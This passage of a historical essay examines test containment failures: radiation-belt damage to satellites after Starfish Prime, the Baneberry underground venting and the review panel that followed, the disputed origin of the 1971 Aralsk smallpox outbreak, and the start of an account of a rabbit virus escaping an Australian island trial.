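The evidence for other damage is patchier. Vittitoe cites trouble in some radio receivers and surge arresters that tripped on an aircraft trailing a long antenna. Some accounts say the pulse also damaged a microwave link and cut off telephone calls from Kauai, while others say telephones, radio and television in Hawaii kept working.

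Arms Control Wonk (2011), a blog on nuclear policy, uses the 1 per cent figure to argue against the more alarming predictions about pulse attacks. The figure does show that the damage in Hawaii has been exaggerated, but it is a poor guide to how much damage another pulse might do. Vittitoe notes that a pulse with a higher peak or a faster rise would have caused more failures, and that the stronger magnetic field over the central United States would have produced a higher peak. The damage was small partly because of Hawaii's location and the way its street lights were wired, neither of which the testers had planned.

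### The artificial radiation belt

The second surprise did more harm, although scientists had predicted something like it. In October 1957 Nicholas Christofilos, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, proposed exploding a nuclear bomb high above the Earth to create a lasting shell of electrons. A bomb's radioactive debris gives off fast electrons, which the Earth's magnetic field can trap. The trapped electrons spiral around the field lines, bounce between north and south, and drift around the planet. Christofilos hoped that a dense enough shell would destroy incoming missiles as they flew through it.

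The Argus nuclear tests of 1958 examined whether electrons from a high-altitude explosion would become trapped in the Earth's magnetic field. James Van Allen, who had just discovered the Earth's natural radiation belts, supplied the instruments for a satellite that detected a new shell of electrons after each explosion. According to Gombosi and colleagues, the tests also showed that such electrons could damage spacecraft. Van Allen asked the government in February 1959 to declassify the results, and presented them at a scientific meeting later that year.

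So Christofilos was right about the kind of effect, and the evidence was public three years before Starfish Prime. It was harder to predict how strong a belt a large bomb would make, because that depended on the fraction of electrons that Earth's magnetic field would trap. A rough calculation would still have given cause for concern. Even if only half of Starfish Prime's energy came from fission, its debris would have given off about 400 times as many electrons as the debris from an Argus shot.

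Argus was more misleading about how long a belt would last. The first two shells lasted about three weeks, and the third about a month. Gombosi and colleagues think natural magnetic storms probably cut the first two short. Anyone who took these shells as a guide would have expected the electrons from Starfish Prime to be gone by the end of summer.

In the most stable part of the belt, the electrons from Starfish Prime were still up to ten times as intense as the natural level well over a year after the test, and satellites could detect them for several years. Early measurements suggested that the electrons would thin out over months at most, but by the end of 1964 the remaining ones were declining on a timescale of up to two years. Extrapolating from the first few weeks, even with good data, would therefore have underestimated how long the radiation would last. The US Air Force had a satellite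 called STARAD built in sixty days to track the belt, and it also showed the radiation fading much more slowly than expected.

### The satellites

*Collateral Damage to Satellites from an EMP Attack* (Conrad, Gurtman and colleagues, 2010), a report for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, counts 24 satellites that were in orbit at the time of the test or were launched in the weeks after it. It concludes that Starfish Prime damaged at least eight of them. The table shows some of the better-documented cases, with details from this report and from Gombosi and colleagues.

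| Satellite | Owner | Launched | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariel 1 | Britain and the US | 26 April 1962 | Solar power fell by 25%; first power failure 104 hours after the test |
| Transit 4B | US Navy | 15 November 1961 | Solar power fell by 22% in 20 days; stopped transmitting on 2 August |
| TRAAC | US | 15 November 1961 | Solar power fell by 22% in 28 days; stopped transmitting on 14 August |
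| Telstar 1 | AT&T | 10 July 1962 | Command system faltered in August and failed completely on 21 February 1963 |
| Explorer 15 | US | 27 October 1962 | Power failures, then permanent failure of its encoder on 30 January 1963 |

The evidence is best for Transit 4B and TRAAC, because both carried circuits that monitored their solar cells. The cells lost 17 and 18 per cent of their output over almost eight months before the test, and more than that in less than a month after it. Measurements from TRAAC suggest that the daily dose of electrons rose more than two hundredfold.

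Starfish Prime's role in other cases is less clear. Explorer 15 was launched five days after a Soviet high-altitude test, and two more Soviet tests in the following week added more electrons, so Starfish Prime may not have caused all of the satellite's damage. Conrad and colleagues list the Canadian satellite Alouette 1 as damaged but saved by its generous design, while Gombosi and colleagues list it as reportedly unharmed. The count of damaged satellites could also be too low, because some of the satellites in orbit were secret or Soviet and their owners had reasons not to publish their faults.

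Telstar, which relayed television and telephone calls across the Atlantic, is the most famous of the losses. AT&T had paid for the satellite and its launch. One aim of the project was to measure the radiation in orbit, because, Dickieson wrote in a 1963 account of the project, existing knowledge was "not adequate as a basis for design of a long-lived satellite". When the command system began to fail, engineers revived it with modified commands, which worked for several months. Conrad and colleagues write that laboratory tests clearly traced the failure to radiation damage in certain transistors. Gombosi and colleagues are less sure that anyone established the exact process.

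Telstar went into orbit the day after the explosion, and Alouette and Explorer 15 followed months later. A boundary drawn around an area on the day of the test, however large, could not have protected these satellites, because the radiation was still there when they arrived. To bound this effect, the testers would have had to predict how long the radiation belt would last and which orbits it would cross, and then warn everyone who planned to use those orbits. Those at risk included a telephone company and the governments of other countries, none of which had any part in the test.

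Quick detection did not help much either. Ariel 1 was 7,400 km from Johnston Atoll, and its radiation counter went off scale within about 20 seconds of the explosion. Another satellite mapped the core of the new belt within hours. But nobody could remove the electrons, so the testers could only decide whether to add more with further tests.

That became urgent because the astronaut Walter Schirra was due to orbit the Earth that autumn. On 5 September President Kennedy met the defence secretary, NASA officials and other experts to discuss the danger, and the administration postponed further high-altitude tests until after the flight. Schirra returned safely. A few days later an Air Force spokesman said the radiation left by Starfish Prime would have killed him if he had flown above 640 km.

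The street light failures are better known, but the satellite losses were more serious and probably would be again. Scientific American's *High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions Dangerous, but not for Reasons Gingrich Cites* argues that a future explosion of this kind would mainly threaten satellites, not power systems on the ground. The extent of the damage is still hard to predict. In 2010, after decades of research, Conrad and colleagues estimated that forecasts of the trapped radiation from a nuclear explosion could still be wrong by a factor of ten to a hundred, compared with a factor of 2.5 for the predicted yield of Castle Bravo.

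## The Baneberry underground test of 1970 and the review panel that followed

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which allowed nuclear explosions only underground, and only if they sent no radioactive debris across the testing country's border. Testers in Nevada now had to keep the debris in the rock, rather than keep people out of the path of the fallout as they had tried to do at Bikini.

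Containment failed badly in December 1970 during an underground test called Baneberry. The Atomic Energy Commission stopped testing for about six months and created a panel to review how each future test would be contained. The panel's record is unusually well documented, mainly in *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* (1989), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress.

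### How rock holds an explosion

One chapter of that study, *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions*, explains how the surrounding rock holds in the gas. Within a few tenths of a second, the explosion vaporises the rock around it and pushes out a cavity full of steam and other gases. The shock wave drives the surrounding rock outwards, and the rock then springs back and locks around the cavity, as the stones of an arch hold each other up. This compressed shell, called the containment cage, presses inwards harder than the gas presses outwards, so it closes cracks and stops new ones from forming.

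The cavity usually collapses within a few hours, and the cold rock falling into it condenses the steam. Pores in the rock absorb gases that do not condense, and the weight of the rock above limits how far cracks can grow. Crews fill the shaft with gravel, sand and solid plugs, known as stemming, and block the insides of the measuring cables to stop gas from escaping up the shaft.

Testers relied on this mechanism before they understood it. For more than a decade, they explained how the rock contained the explosions by a hypothetical "mystical magical membrane". Their first rule for depth came from a single 1.7-kiloton test in 1957, and set the depth in feet at 300 times the cube root of the yield in kilotons. The next few tests were deeper than the rule required because deeper tunnels were easier to dig. The first test at exactly the depth it prescribed, Blanca in October 1958, vented to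 the surface.

The testers then added a few hundred feet as a safety margin. By 1989 the rule for depth in feet was roughly 400 times the cube root of the yield in kilotons, with a minimum of 600 feet. Planners used the highest yield they thought the device could physically produce. Baneberry had an announced yield of 10 kilotons, for which this rule gives about 860 feet. Its depth was 278 metres (912 feet), so it was deep enough for its announced yield even by the 1989 rule.

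### What happened at Baneberry

The Livermore weapons laboratory fired Baneberry at Yucca Flat, on the Nevada Test Site, on 18 December 1970. Everything seemed normal for three and a half minutes, then radioactive gas began escaping from the ground about 90 metres from the shaft.

Aerial photographs indicate that the fissure opened within two seconds of the explosion, according to *Evaluation of Cavity Collapse and Surface Crater Formation* (Pawloski, 2012). Gas escaped along 96 metres of it. In earlier ventings, the collapse of the ground above the cavity had reduced or stopped the leak. At Baneberry the ground collapsed after 16.5 minutes, but steam kept escaping fairly rapidly for about two hours and vapour for nearly a day.

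The cloud rose as high as three kilometres. Monitors tracked radioactive material as far as the Canadian border, which raised doubts about whether the United States was complying with the treaty. Fallout reached 86 workers at the site. Two of them died of leukaemia within four years, though their deaths alone do not establish that the fallout caused the disease.

The test released about 6.7 million curies of radioactivity. The Office of Technology Assessment puts this at 6 per cent of the radiation the explosion generated, compared with an estimated 10 per cent for a test in a hole open to the surface. By these figures, the rock and stemming held back about 40 per cent of what an open hole would have released.

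### Why the ground failed

There had been signs of trouble during drilling. Below 213 metres the hole kept caving in, and crews had to cement and redrill it at least eight times. The ground there was rich in clay, which had caused similar problems in nearby holes drilled for a test in 1966. But other holes in Nevada had been as difficult to drill, and the test went ahead.

Billy Hudson, a Livermore containment scientist, says in *Caging the Dragon* (1995) that the staff knew the hole was hard to drill but did not really know they were in saturated clay. Some of them had questions they would have liked answered before the test, though Hudson thinks none had a reason to expect a venting. The book, from the Defense Nuclear Agency, collects interviews by James Carothers, who chaired the review panel from 1971.

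The planners had paid more attention to another pathway, a pipe that ran from near the device to the surface so that instruments could observe the explosion. They chose the site partly because the properties of its rock would help squeeze this pipe shut. Measurements after the test showed that the gas had escaped through the ground and that neither the pipe nor the stemming had contributed to the leak.

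The official investigation blamed an unusual amount of water at shallow depth. Wet ground absorbed more of the explosion's energy than the drier ground the testers were used to, so the bomb had the effect of a larger one. Wendell Weart, who took part in the investigation, adds that the water may also have supplied a large reservoir of gases that do not easily condense, which kept the cavity at high pressure for longer. A fault then gave the gas a route upwards. Nobody knew about the fault before the test, although it passed within 1.3 cavity radii of the bomb, or roughly 50 metres by the usual formula for cavity size.

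Later studies gave more weight to the clay. *A scenario for the containment failure of Baneberry* (Systems, Science and Software, reporting work from 1974–75) found that more than half the material around the bomb was clay, which had almost no strength, and concluded that the containment cage had never formed. A buried slope of hard rock also reflected part of the shock back. *Numerical Simulation of the Baneberry Event* (Terhune, Glenn and colleagues, 1979) calculated how a sequence of shock effects could have opened the fissure.

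The leak would have been hard to foresee from a list of known hazards. Pawloski notes that the fault system and the hard slope had each been present at larger-yield tests that stayed contained, and that two or more of Baneberry's undesirable features had sometimes occurred together without a leak. At Baneberry, all of them were present at an unusually shallow depth.

Simple calculations would probably not have helped either. John Rambo, who worked on the simulations, recalls that one-dimensional models run after the test still seemed to show a containment cage. Years later, the first attempt with a two-dimensional model showed the cage failing. In 1989 the *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions* chapter still called the exact cause a mystery. A later three-dimensional simulation at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory needed about 40 million zones to represent the geology. The people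 who rewrote the rules in 1971 therefore did so without a settled explanation of the failure.

### The Containment Evaluation Panel

The commission already had a review body, the Test Evaluation Panel. After Baneberry, the commission added members with a wider knowledge of geology and groundwater to the panel and renamed it the Containment Evaluation Panel, which first met in March 1971. Scolman, a former test director, told Carothers that the old panel had never been a particular problem, but that test staff "worried mightily" about getting past the new one.

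The panel had a chairman and up to 11 members. Six came from the Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories, the Defense Nuclear Agency, the US Geological Survey and the Desert Research Institute, one each, and the panel added three to five others for their expertise. The members' institutions nominated them, and the manager of the government's Nevada office approved them and appointed the chairman.

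A laboratory presented its containment plan two to three months before the test, according to *The Nuclear Testing Program*, another chapter of the 1989 study. By then the Geological Survey had looked for faults, hard rock that could reflect a shock, clay, water, and carbonate rock, which gives off carbon dioxide when an explosion heats it. The laboratory had taken samples and photographed the inside of the hole. It had to justify the depth and the stemming design, and state the maximum credible yield. About one drill hole in 25 proved unsuitable for its proposed test.

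Each member gave a separate written judgement instead of voting, and graded the plan A for high confidence in containment, B for less but still adequate confidence, or C for some doubt. A member could also decline to grade the plan. Under the rules, members had to ignore cost, schedule and the aims of the test.

Formally, the panel could only advise. The Nevada manager decided whether to request permission to fire, and officials in Washington decided whether to grant it. In practice, one doubtful member could hold up a test. Jack House of Los Alamos called a C rating "the death knell", and by 1989 no plan that any member had rated C had gone forward for approval.

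This perfect record is weaker evidence of caution than it seems. Carothers would not forward a plan with a C and usually suggested that the laboratory come back with more information. One geologist gave a C because a method of studying the site was unfamiliar, then changed the grade after House's team visited Denver to explain it. That may be how a review ought to work, but the absence of Cs doesn't show how often members had doubts.

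The panel sometimes changed the plan for a test. It rejected the first site proposed for Riola, and the laboratory moved the test. Shortly before another test, Galena, instruments suggested that the stemming might contain a gap of about 30 feet. The laboratory was sure there was no gap but could not prove it. The panel assumed that the gap existed and let the test go ahead only after deciding that the remaining stemming was good enough, and the explosion stayed contained.

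The panel depended heavily on what sponsors told it. It accepted the laboratory's figure for maximum yield and trusted field crews to build what the plan described. In the Defense Nuclear Agency interviews, Rambo describes presenting a test called Barnwell, for which Rambo's calculations suggested that a weak layer above the bomb would reflect the shock and undo the containment cage. Rambo brought six notebooks of slides in case anyone asked, but a panel member remarked that calculations made no difference, and the discussion moved on. After the explosion, radiation climbed through the stemming as far as the last plug. None escaped, but Rambo thought the test had come very close to leaking. A reviewer with the power to demand those notebooks would have been more useful than another grade.

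### What stood ready on the day

Even after the panel approved a test, the testers had to plan for a leak. A Test Controller alone decided whether and when to fire, with advice from a senior weapons scientist, a radiation scientist, a meteorologist and a doctor. In the final week before a test, the Controller and these advisers reviewed the weather, the location of everyone on the site, and whether crews had built the stemming as planned.

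The night before a test, the weather service sent up balloons to measure the wind, and non-essential staff left the area. In the morning, forecasters mapped the fallout that an accidental venting would produce and used the map to estimate doses, including the thyroid dose to an infant in a family with milk cows. The Environmental Protection Agency then placed its monitoring staff along the forecast path, and an emergency response team stood by. The controller could delay the test if the weather was unsuitable.

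Some of this preparation came directly from Baneberry. Scolman recalled that before the accident, crews cleared only part of the forward area, depending on which laboratory was testing, and that afterwards they cleared all of it for every test. These measures limited the harm from a wrong forecast, which the commanders at Castle Bravo had been poorly placed to do.

### The record before and after

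The Office of Technology Assessment counts 25.3 million curies from 30 major underground releases between 1958 and 1970. From 1971 to 1988, all releases combined totaled about 54,000 curies, less than a hundredth of what Baneberry released. A person standing at the most exposed point on the site boundary for every test in those years would have received the equivalent of 32 extra minutes of natural background radiation.

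Comparing the totals may exaggerate what the reform achieved. Four tests produced 85 per cent of the earlier total, and three of them took place in 1962, so before Baneberry the testers had gone eight years without a release that large. But the smaller releases shrank too. The other 26 before 1971 averaged about 146,000 curies each, more than 20 times the amount released in the largest containment failure after the reform.

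The panel considered a test successful if normal monitoring equipment could detect no radioactivity off the site and there was no unanticipated release on it. By this definition, four of the more than 200 tests after 1970 failed. The table also includes two accidents that the panel did not count. Grades for early tests were Roman numerals instead of letters, with I roughly equal to A.

| Test | Date | Panel's grades | Release (curies) | Counted as a failure |
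|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camphor | June 1971 | six I | 360 | yes |
| Diagonal Line | November 1971 | all A except one B | 6,800 | yes |
| Riola | September 1980 | eight A | 3,100 | yes |
| Midas Myth | February 1984 | nine A | none | no |
| Agrini | March 1984 | seven A, two B | 690 | yes |
| Mighty Oak | April 1986 | – | 36,000 | no |

The grades gave little warning, because members had high confidence in nearly all of these tests. Both Bs for Agrini reflected its new stemming plan. Diagonal Line was a partial exception. The panel thought that carbon dioxide from the rock would probably cause a slow leak, but did not expect it to be detectable off the site. Officials decided that the test was worth the risk, and monitors detected the leak off the site. The testers never used that part of the site again.

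Containment failed in the Riola test after the bomb produced only a small fraction of its expected yield. Planners set the depth by the largest credible yield, but this did not cover every case, because a weak explosion is less likely to form a good containment cage and so can be harder to contain. All three containment failures in vertical shafts came from tests of under 20 kilotons.

### The critics and the study's reply

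Critics complained that the government did not announce every test. It could also keep quiet about a slow leak if it expected nobody to detect radioactivity outside the site. The panel drew many of its members from the organisations that ran the tests and reserved no seat for people living downwind. Carothers insisted that members gave their own judgement and did not represent their employers, but conceded that outsiders usually met such claims with "a raised eyebrow".

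The definition of failure was also open to criticism. Three hours after the Midas Myth explosion, the ground collapsed and injured workers, one of whom later died of complications. The panel did not count this as a containment failure because no radioactivity escaped. Nobody had analysed the risk of a collapse because no tunnel test had ever produced a crater, although tests in vertical shafts at the same yield and depth sometimes had.

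At Mighty Oak, radioactive material broke through two of the three barriers in the tunnel and destroyed $32 million of equipment. The testers later ventilated the tunnel, which released more than three times as much radioactivity as all the containment failures and slow leaks since 1970 combined. The panel did not count this release either, because it was intentional and controlled.

The study answered some of these complaints with data. Its totals included unannounced tests and deliberate releases, so the improvement does not depend on the panel's definition. It found "essentially no possibility" that a significant release could go undetected, because the site and the area around it were monitored separately. Rock samples showed no lasting damage far from the cavities, so the study also rejected the idea that repeated explosions had left one of the test mountains too weak to contain further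 tests.

The study largely supported the critics' position on secrecy. It argued that secrecy did little to hide the tests and added to public mistrust, and it recommended announcing every test, or at least every one that released radioactivity.

The study concluded, less convincingly, that the chance of an accidental release was "as remote as possible" and that nobody had identified further improvements. Carothers's interviews describe stronger and faster tunnel doors that Sandia developed after Mighty Oak. The panel had also never defined "adequate" confidence. As the study pointed out, it might have meant a one in 100 chance of failure or one in a million.

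### What made the improvement possible

Unlike the planners of Castle Bravo and Starfish Prime, the panel could draw on a long series of similar tests. The United States fired about a dozen a year in the same few areas of Nevada. From 1976 it also kept to a 150-kiloton limit set in a 1974 treaty with the Soviet Union, so later tests were unlikely to exceed all earlier experience as Bravo had. The limit also allowed the study to estimate a worst case, a massive venting that would release about as much radioactivity as a 15-kiloton explosion above ground.

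Because the physics did not change from one test to the next, a stemming design's success in one hole was good evidence that it would work in another with similar rock. The testers learned most of what they knew about dangerous ground from experience, and after each failure they could add to the list of conditions to avoid, such as saturated clay. Anyone who wanted to copy the panel for AI tests would need a substitute for this unchanging physics.

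The testers also took measurements underground even when nothing escaped. Detectors between the plugs often showed how far radiation had risen, and in about half of the vertical tests it never passed the first plug. These measurements let the testers learn from near misses such as Barnwell. In tunnel tests, crews could go back in and inspect the damage, though experts still disagreed about what had gone wrong at Mighty Oak.

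A long run of successes could also weaken the system. Jerry Kennedy, the test director for Camphor, recalled that earlier tunnel tests had gone so well that people thought containment was "a piece of cake" and used less stemming. During Camphor, hot gas went through the tunnel and stopped only at the last steel door, which crews had repeatedly tested and sealed against leaks. At Los Alamos, which had no leaks after Baneberry, Robert Brownlee found it hard to defend the containment staff against colleagues who wanted to cut it. Failures at the other organisations helped his case, because they showed there were still things nobody understood.

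## The Aralsk smallpox outbreak, 1971

After Baneberry, investigators knew which test had failed and could measure what had escaped. A smallpox outbreak in the Soviet Union the following summer may also have come from a weapons test, but outsiders still can't be sure the test took place.

Ten people caught smallpox in Aralsk, a city of about 50,000 on the northern shore of the Aral Sea in Soviet Kazakhstan, and three died. The first to catch it was a young woman who had just returned from a voyage on the research ship *Lev Berg*. The ship had passed Vozrozhdeniya Island, where the Soviet military tested biological weapons in the open air. According to a former Soviet official, it came within 15 km of the island, inside a 40 km keep-out area.

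*The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan* (Tucker and Zilinskas, 2002) is the main public source. It contains a translation of a secret report that Soviet health officials wrote in October 1971, and an analysis by Alan Zelicoff, a physician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. The Soviet officials thought the woman had probably caught smallpox during a stop ashore, and they never mentioned a test. Zelicoff attributes her infection to a test on the island.

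### How the outbreak spread

The woman, known in the translation only as Patient 1, was a 24-year-old fisheries researcher. When she came home on 11 August, a doctor found she had a cough and a fever of 39°C. A rash followed, but nobody recognised it as smallpox. She recovered and left for Alma-Ata, then the capital of Kazakhstan, to get married. Her nine-year-old brother fell ill on 27 August. A paediatrician diagnosed hives, and the boy went back to school on 13 September.

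By then two more people were ill, a neighbour and a 23-year-old teacher who had visited the family during both illnesses. Doctors treated the teacher first for concussion and then for measles, and the neighbour for pneumonia and a skin disease. A hospital doctor first suspected smallpox on 21 September, almost six weeks after Patient 1 came home. The delay is understandable, because the Soviet Union had eliminated smallpox in 1936 and had last recorded an imported outbreak in 1961.

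The authorities then acted quickly, closing the city at noon on 24 September and soon surrounding it with 200 soldiers in a cordon about 20 km long. Medical teams went from house to house, isolated people who had been near the patients, and gave 42,899 vaccinations. The last patients fell ill around the start of October, and the quarantine ended on 11 October. The outbreak killed three people, the teacher and two babies, none of whom had been vaccinated before it began.

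### Evidence for a weapons test

The military first used the island for field tests in 1936 and relied largely on natural conditions to limit the hazard zone. The wind usually blew from north to south, so the staff lived at the northern end, and the mainland was about 125 km downwind. Strong sunlight and heat would kill most microbes in the open. Tucker and Zilinskas judge that the risk to populated areas was extremely low, but this does not account for ships, which could come much closer to the island than any town was.

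The only direct testimony that a test caused the outbreak comes from Pyotr Burgasov, a former chief sanitary physician of the Soviet Union. In a newspaper interview in November 2001, Burgasov said that the military had tested smallpox on the island and a technician on a research ship had become infected and carried the disease to Aralsk. He is also the only source for the distances of 15 km and 40 km. By his account, he told Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, who ordered him not to mention it again.

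Burgasov is a poor witness. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that he still blamed infected meat for the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, although the anthrax came from a military laboratory. He also said that everyone who caught smallpox in Aralsk had died, but seven of the ten survived. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, noted that he had not given a year for the test.

Still, Burgasov described the ship, the technician and the infected children months before the Soviet report became public, so he evidently knew about the outbreak. That doesn't establish its cause, because a senior health official would probably have heard about any smallpox outbreak. But he still denied another weapons accident, so it is hard to see why he would have invented this one.

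Other support is indirect. Serguei Popov, a former Soviet weapons researcher, wrote in an expert commentary that Tucker and Zilinskas collected that the military had tested smallpox on the island in the early 1970s. But Popov's employer did not exist in 1971, so he probably learned this later. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's Al Zelicoff searches for clues to Soviet super smallpox strain*, no historical document describes a smallpox test that year.

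Zelicoff also suspected an unusual strain because all three deaths were from a rare form of smallpox that causes bleeding. D. A. Henderson, who had led the World Health Organization's campaign against smallpox, replied that ten cases were too few to show much, and that whether someone developed this form probably depended more on the patient than on the virus. Another commentator, Peter Merkle, pointed to an outbreak among American military personnel in Japan in 1945–46, in which 10 of 17 patients died of the same form. Merkle saw no reason to think that outbreak was unnatural.

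### Evidence for infection ashore

The *Lev Berg* stopped at Uyaly, Komsomolsk-on-Ustyurt and Muynak. Patient 1 could have caught smallpox at one of these ports only if an infected person or contaminated goods were there. This is plausible, because Afghanistan had 1,030 recorded cases in 1970 and 482 in the first eight months of 1971, and cargo from the Afghan border travelled down the Amu Darya river to the Aral Sea. Jack Woodall, a specialist in emerging diseases, notes that smallpox from Afghanistan had reached north-eastern Iran by October 1970 and later spread as far as Yugoslavia.

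However, nobody has identified a case in the ports. Sandia National Laboratories treats the absence of reported outbreaks there as evidence against the shore account, but this evidence is weak because the Soviet Union did not report the Aralsk outbreak either. The health officials wrote in October 1971 that they were still investigating the places where the ship had stopped, and Woodall was asking for the results more than 30 years later.

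It is also unclear whether Patient 1 went ashore. According to the Soviet report, she visited all three towns and bought a towel, some fabric and a dress in Muynak. But when Zelicoff telephoned her in May 2002, she said she had never left the ship, because only the men were allowed to.

Woodall sees no reason for her to have lied, whereas officials who suspected a secret test would have had a reason to change the record. Still, the shopping trip would be an odd thing to invent, because the officials themselves ruled out Muynak as the source. The reported trip was on 4 August, only two days before they thought she fell ill. Woodall suggests that someone else may have bought the goods for her and that she forgot.

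The officials also recorded that a friend on the ship, "P.", had fallen ill a day before Patient 1. The two women blamed their illness on the cold they had felt while casting nets. However, Patient 1 told Zelicoff that nobody on board had been ill. Doctors tested P.'s blood, but the report omits the result. A positive result would suggest that the women had been exposed together, either on deck or in a town.

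### What the dates can settle

The ship stopped at Uyaly on 29 July and at Komsomolsk-on-Ustyurt on 31 July. Zelicoff estimates from its route that it was south of the island on about 30 July. He puts the usual time between infection and first symptoms at 11 to 15 days, while *Bioterrorism as a public health threat* gives 10 to 12. Counting back from the start of Patient 1's illness gives these likely dates of infection:

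| Start of illness | If symptoms take 11–15 days | If symptoms take 10–12 days |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August (Soviet report) | 22–26 July | 25–27 July |
| 11 August (Patient 1's account) | 27–31 July | 30 July–1 August |

If the Soviet date is right, Patient 1 probably caught smallpox before the ship reached any of these places. Woodall calculates that some later patients may have fallen ill only eight days after infection. An incubation period that short would just allow Patient 1 to have been infected at Uyaly on 29 July, but not near the island a day later. The test account can therefore be right only if her illness started later than the officials said.

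Her brother's illness somewhat supports the later date. He fell ill 16 days after 11 August and 21 days after 6 August. Ronald Atlas and Richard Clover, of the University of Louisville, find the shorter gap more plausible. But the boy couldn't have caught smallpox from his sister before she came home on 11 August. She could still have infected him a day or two after that even if her illness had begun on the 6th. The officials were also careless with dates, and gave the start of the expedition as both 15 June and 18 July.

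If the later date is right, the stops at Uyaly and Komsomolsk and the passage near the island all fall within the 11-to-15-day range. Zelicoff stresses how well 30 July fits Patient 1's memory of when she fell ill, but he chose that date from the ship's likely position because no public record gives the date of a test. The fit shows that the ship was near the island at a suitable time, but not that anyone released smallpox there.

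Zelicoff concluded that the origin of the outbreak "cannot be in doubt". Woodall thought there was too little evidence to choose between a port and a test, and Rigdon and Fricker, in a later account, called the evidence for a test circumstantial. A test seems somewhat more likely, mainly because of Burgasov's admission and because no case is known from the ports. But this conclusion depends heavily on an unreliable official and on one woman's memory of events three decades earlier.

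### If a test was the source

If Burgasov's figures are right, the ship was 25 km inside the boundary, so the testers may have drawn it in a sensible place but failed to keep people out. Nobody has explained why the ship was there. Its crew may not have known about the keep-out area, or may have ignored it. Patient 1 told Zelicoff that people in the region knew the island was used to test biological weapons. Such a rumour might discourage a landing, but a captain couldn't learn from it how far away to stay or on which days.

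The ship was visiting about 20 research stations around the sea, so someone had presumably planned its route in advance. The Soviet state controlled both the ship and the test site, so the testers could have compared the ship's schedule with their own. They could also have searched the surrounding water before releasing anything, although a search alone might not have been enough, since the American search before Castle Bravo missed the *Lucky Dragon*.

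The one person let through could also infect others, whereas the fallout victims at Bravo could not pass on their radiation dose. The Soviet officials traced how smallpox probably spread in Aralsk. Patient 1 infected her brother, who probably infected the teacher, the neighbour and a five-year-old relative. The neighbour and the relative then infected five members of their own families. The outbreak's four generations had 1, 1, 3 and 5 cases and started roughly two weeks apart.

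If each patient infects *R* other people on average, one case leads to about *R*ⁿ new cases in the *n*th generation. When *R* is greater than 1, the outbreak grows until too few people remain susceptible or someone intervenes. The distance between the ship and the island affects the chance of a first infection, but not how far the disease spreads afterwards.

An infectious agent has no fixed hazard radius because its reach depends on where its hosts go. Patient 1 had travelled on to Alma-Ata before anyone knew she had smallpox. Burgasov said he asked for trains between Alma-Ata and Moscow not to stop at Aralsk, which would have been a sensible precaution whatever had started the outbreak. Animal hosts pose the same problem, as when a rabbit virus escaped from an Australian island trial in 1995.

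Once an infection has escaped from a test, the useful boundary is around people. *Smallpox outbreak scenarios and reactive intervention protocols* describes the standard methods, such as finding cases, tracing their contacts and vaccinating everyone near a case. In Aralsk, officials had isolated all five patients in the last generation of cases by the day they fell ill. If a doctor had recognised smallpox in August, officials could have drawn this boundary much earlier, around one household.

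### How secrecy weakens a boundary

Secrecy would have made that early diagnosis less likely. If the military was testing smallpox nearby, local doctors needed to know that a fever and rash in someone just back from the Aral Sea might be smallpox, but warning them would have revealed the weapons programme. Secrecy also made it hard to explain to ships' crews why they should stay away from the island, or when the danger was greatest.

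If Patient 1 caught smallpox ashore, the boundary around the island may have held, but nobody outside the Soviet military could check. An international agreement required the Soviet Union to report the outbreak to the World Health Organization, but it did not. Zelicoff takes this as a sign of a sinister source, because the country had reported imported smallpox a decade earlier. Woodall replies that the Soviet Union routinely concealed epidemics. Its silence is therefore weak evidence of a test, and would also have made a truthful denial hard to believe.

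Some of the evidence that could settle the question may still exist. Woodall suggests looking for the ship's log, harbour records from the three ports, the expedition's laboratory journal and wind records from Aralsk airport. Samples of the virus might be decisive, because scientists could compare them with the strain then spreading in Afghanistan. In his reply to the commentaries that Tucker and Zilinskas published, Zelicoff wrote that he and others had asked Russian scientists for samples and answers but received neither.

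Sverdlovsk was easier to investigate because anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so the places where people had breathed it in formed a pattern downwind of the laboratory. In Aralsk, a test would have infected only one known person directly. Everyone else caught the disease in the city, so there was no such pattern.

*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes Sverdlovsk as the only well-documented accident in a state biological weapons programme since an international ban took effect in 1975, but says there were almost certainly others. A secret test site with no known accidents may therefore have had several.

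## The escape of a rabbit virus from an island trial in Australia, 1995

Unlike the smallpox in Aralsk, the rabbit virus that spread across Australia in 1995 undoubtedly came from a test. Government scientists were testing it on wild rabbits in fenced enclosures on Wardang Island, about 4 km off the coast of South Australia. It escaped the enclosures in September and was killing rabbits more than 300 km inland by the end of October.

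The trial was a civilian project, and the people involved published its design, its dates and much of the evidence about the escape. The fullest account is *Rabbit haemorrhagic disease and the biological control of wild rabbits* (Cooke and Fenner, 2002). Brian Cooke led the field research, so he was not neutral, but the paper includes several facts that reflect badly on the trial.

### Why Australia wanted the virus

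Wild rabbits arrived from Britain in 1859, and by the 1990s Australia had 200 to 300 million of them. They compete with sheep for pasture and eat young trees. *Managing Vertebrate Pests* (Williams, Parer and colleagues, 1995) describes plots in a South Australian national park where very few seedlings of mulga, a common desert tree, lived more than a few years if rabbits could reach them, even when rabbits were scarce. Myxoma virus had killed huge numbers of rabbits in the 1950s, but the survivors' descendants became resistant.

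Rabbit haemorrhagic disease, which Australians then called rabbit calicivirus disease, appeared in China in 1984 and reached wild rabbits in Spain by 1988. It kills most infected adults within three days. In 1989, Australian ministers agreed to investigate the disease. A German research centre refused to supply the virus because its scientists feared for Australia's native animals, according to *Germans rejected CSIRO call for rabbit virus* (da Silva, 1995). CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, obtained a Czech strain instead and began laboratory tests in 1991.

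Those tests confirmed that the virus killed Australian rabbits, but they could not show whether it would spread among rabbits in natural warrens, how the seasons would affect it or how long it would persist. To find out, the scientists needed a field trial. Wardang Island had natural warrens and no human residents, and the sea separated it from the rabbits on the mainland.

### The layers of the boundary

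The table lists the main barriers that Cooke and Fenner describe, with the effect each could have had on a flying insect.

| Layer | What it consisted of | Effect on a flying insect |
|---|---|---|
| Test sites | Ten sites of one hectare, each inside two rabbit-proof fences | None |
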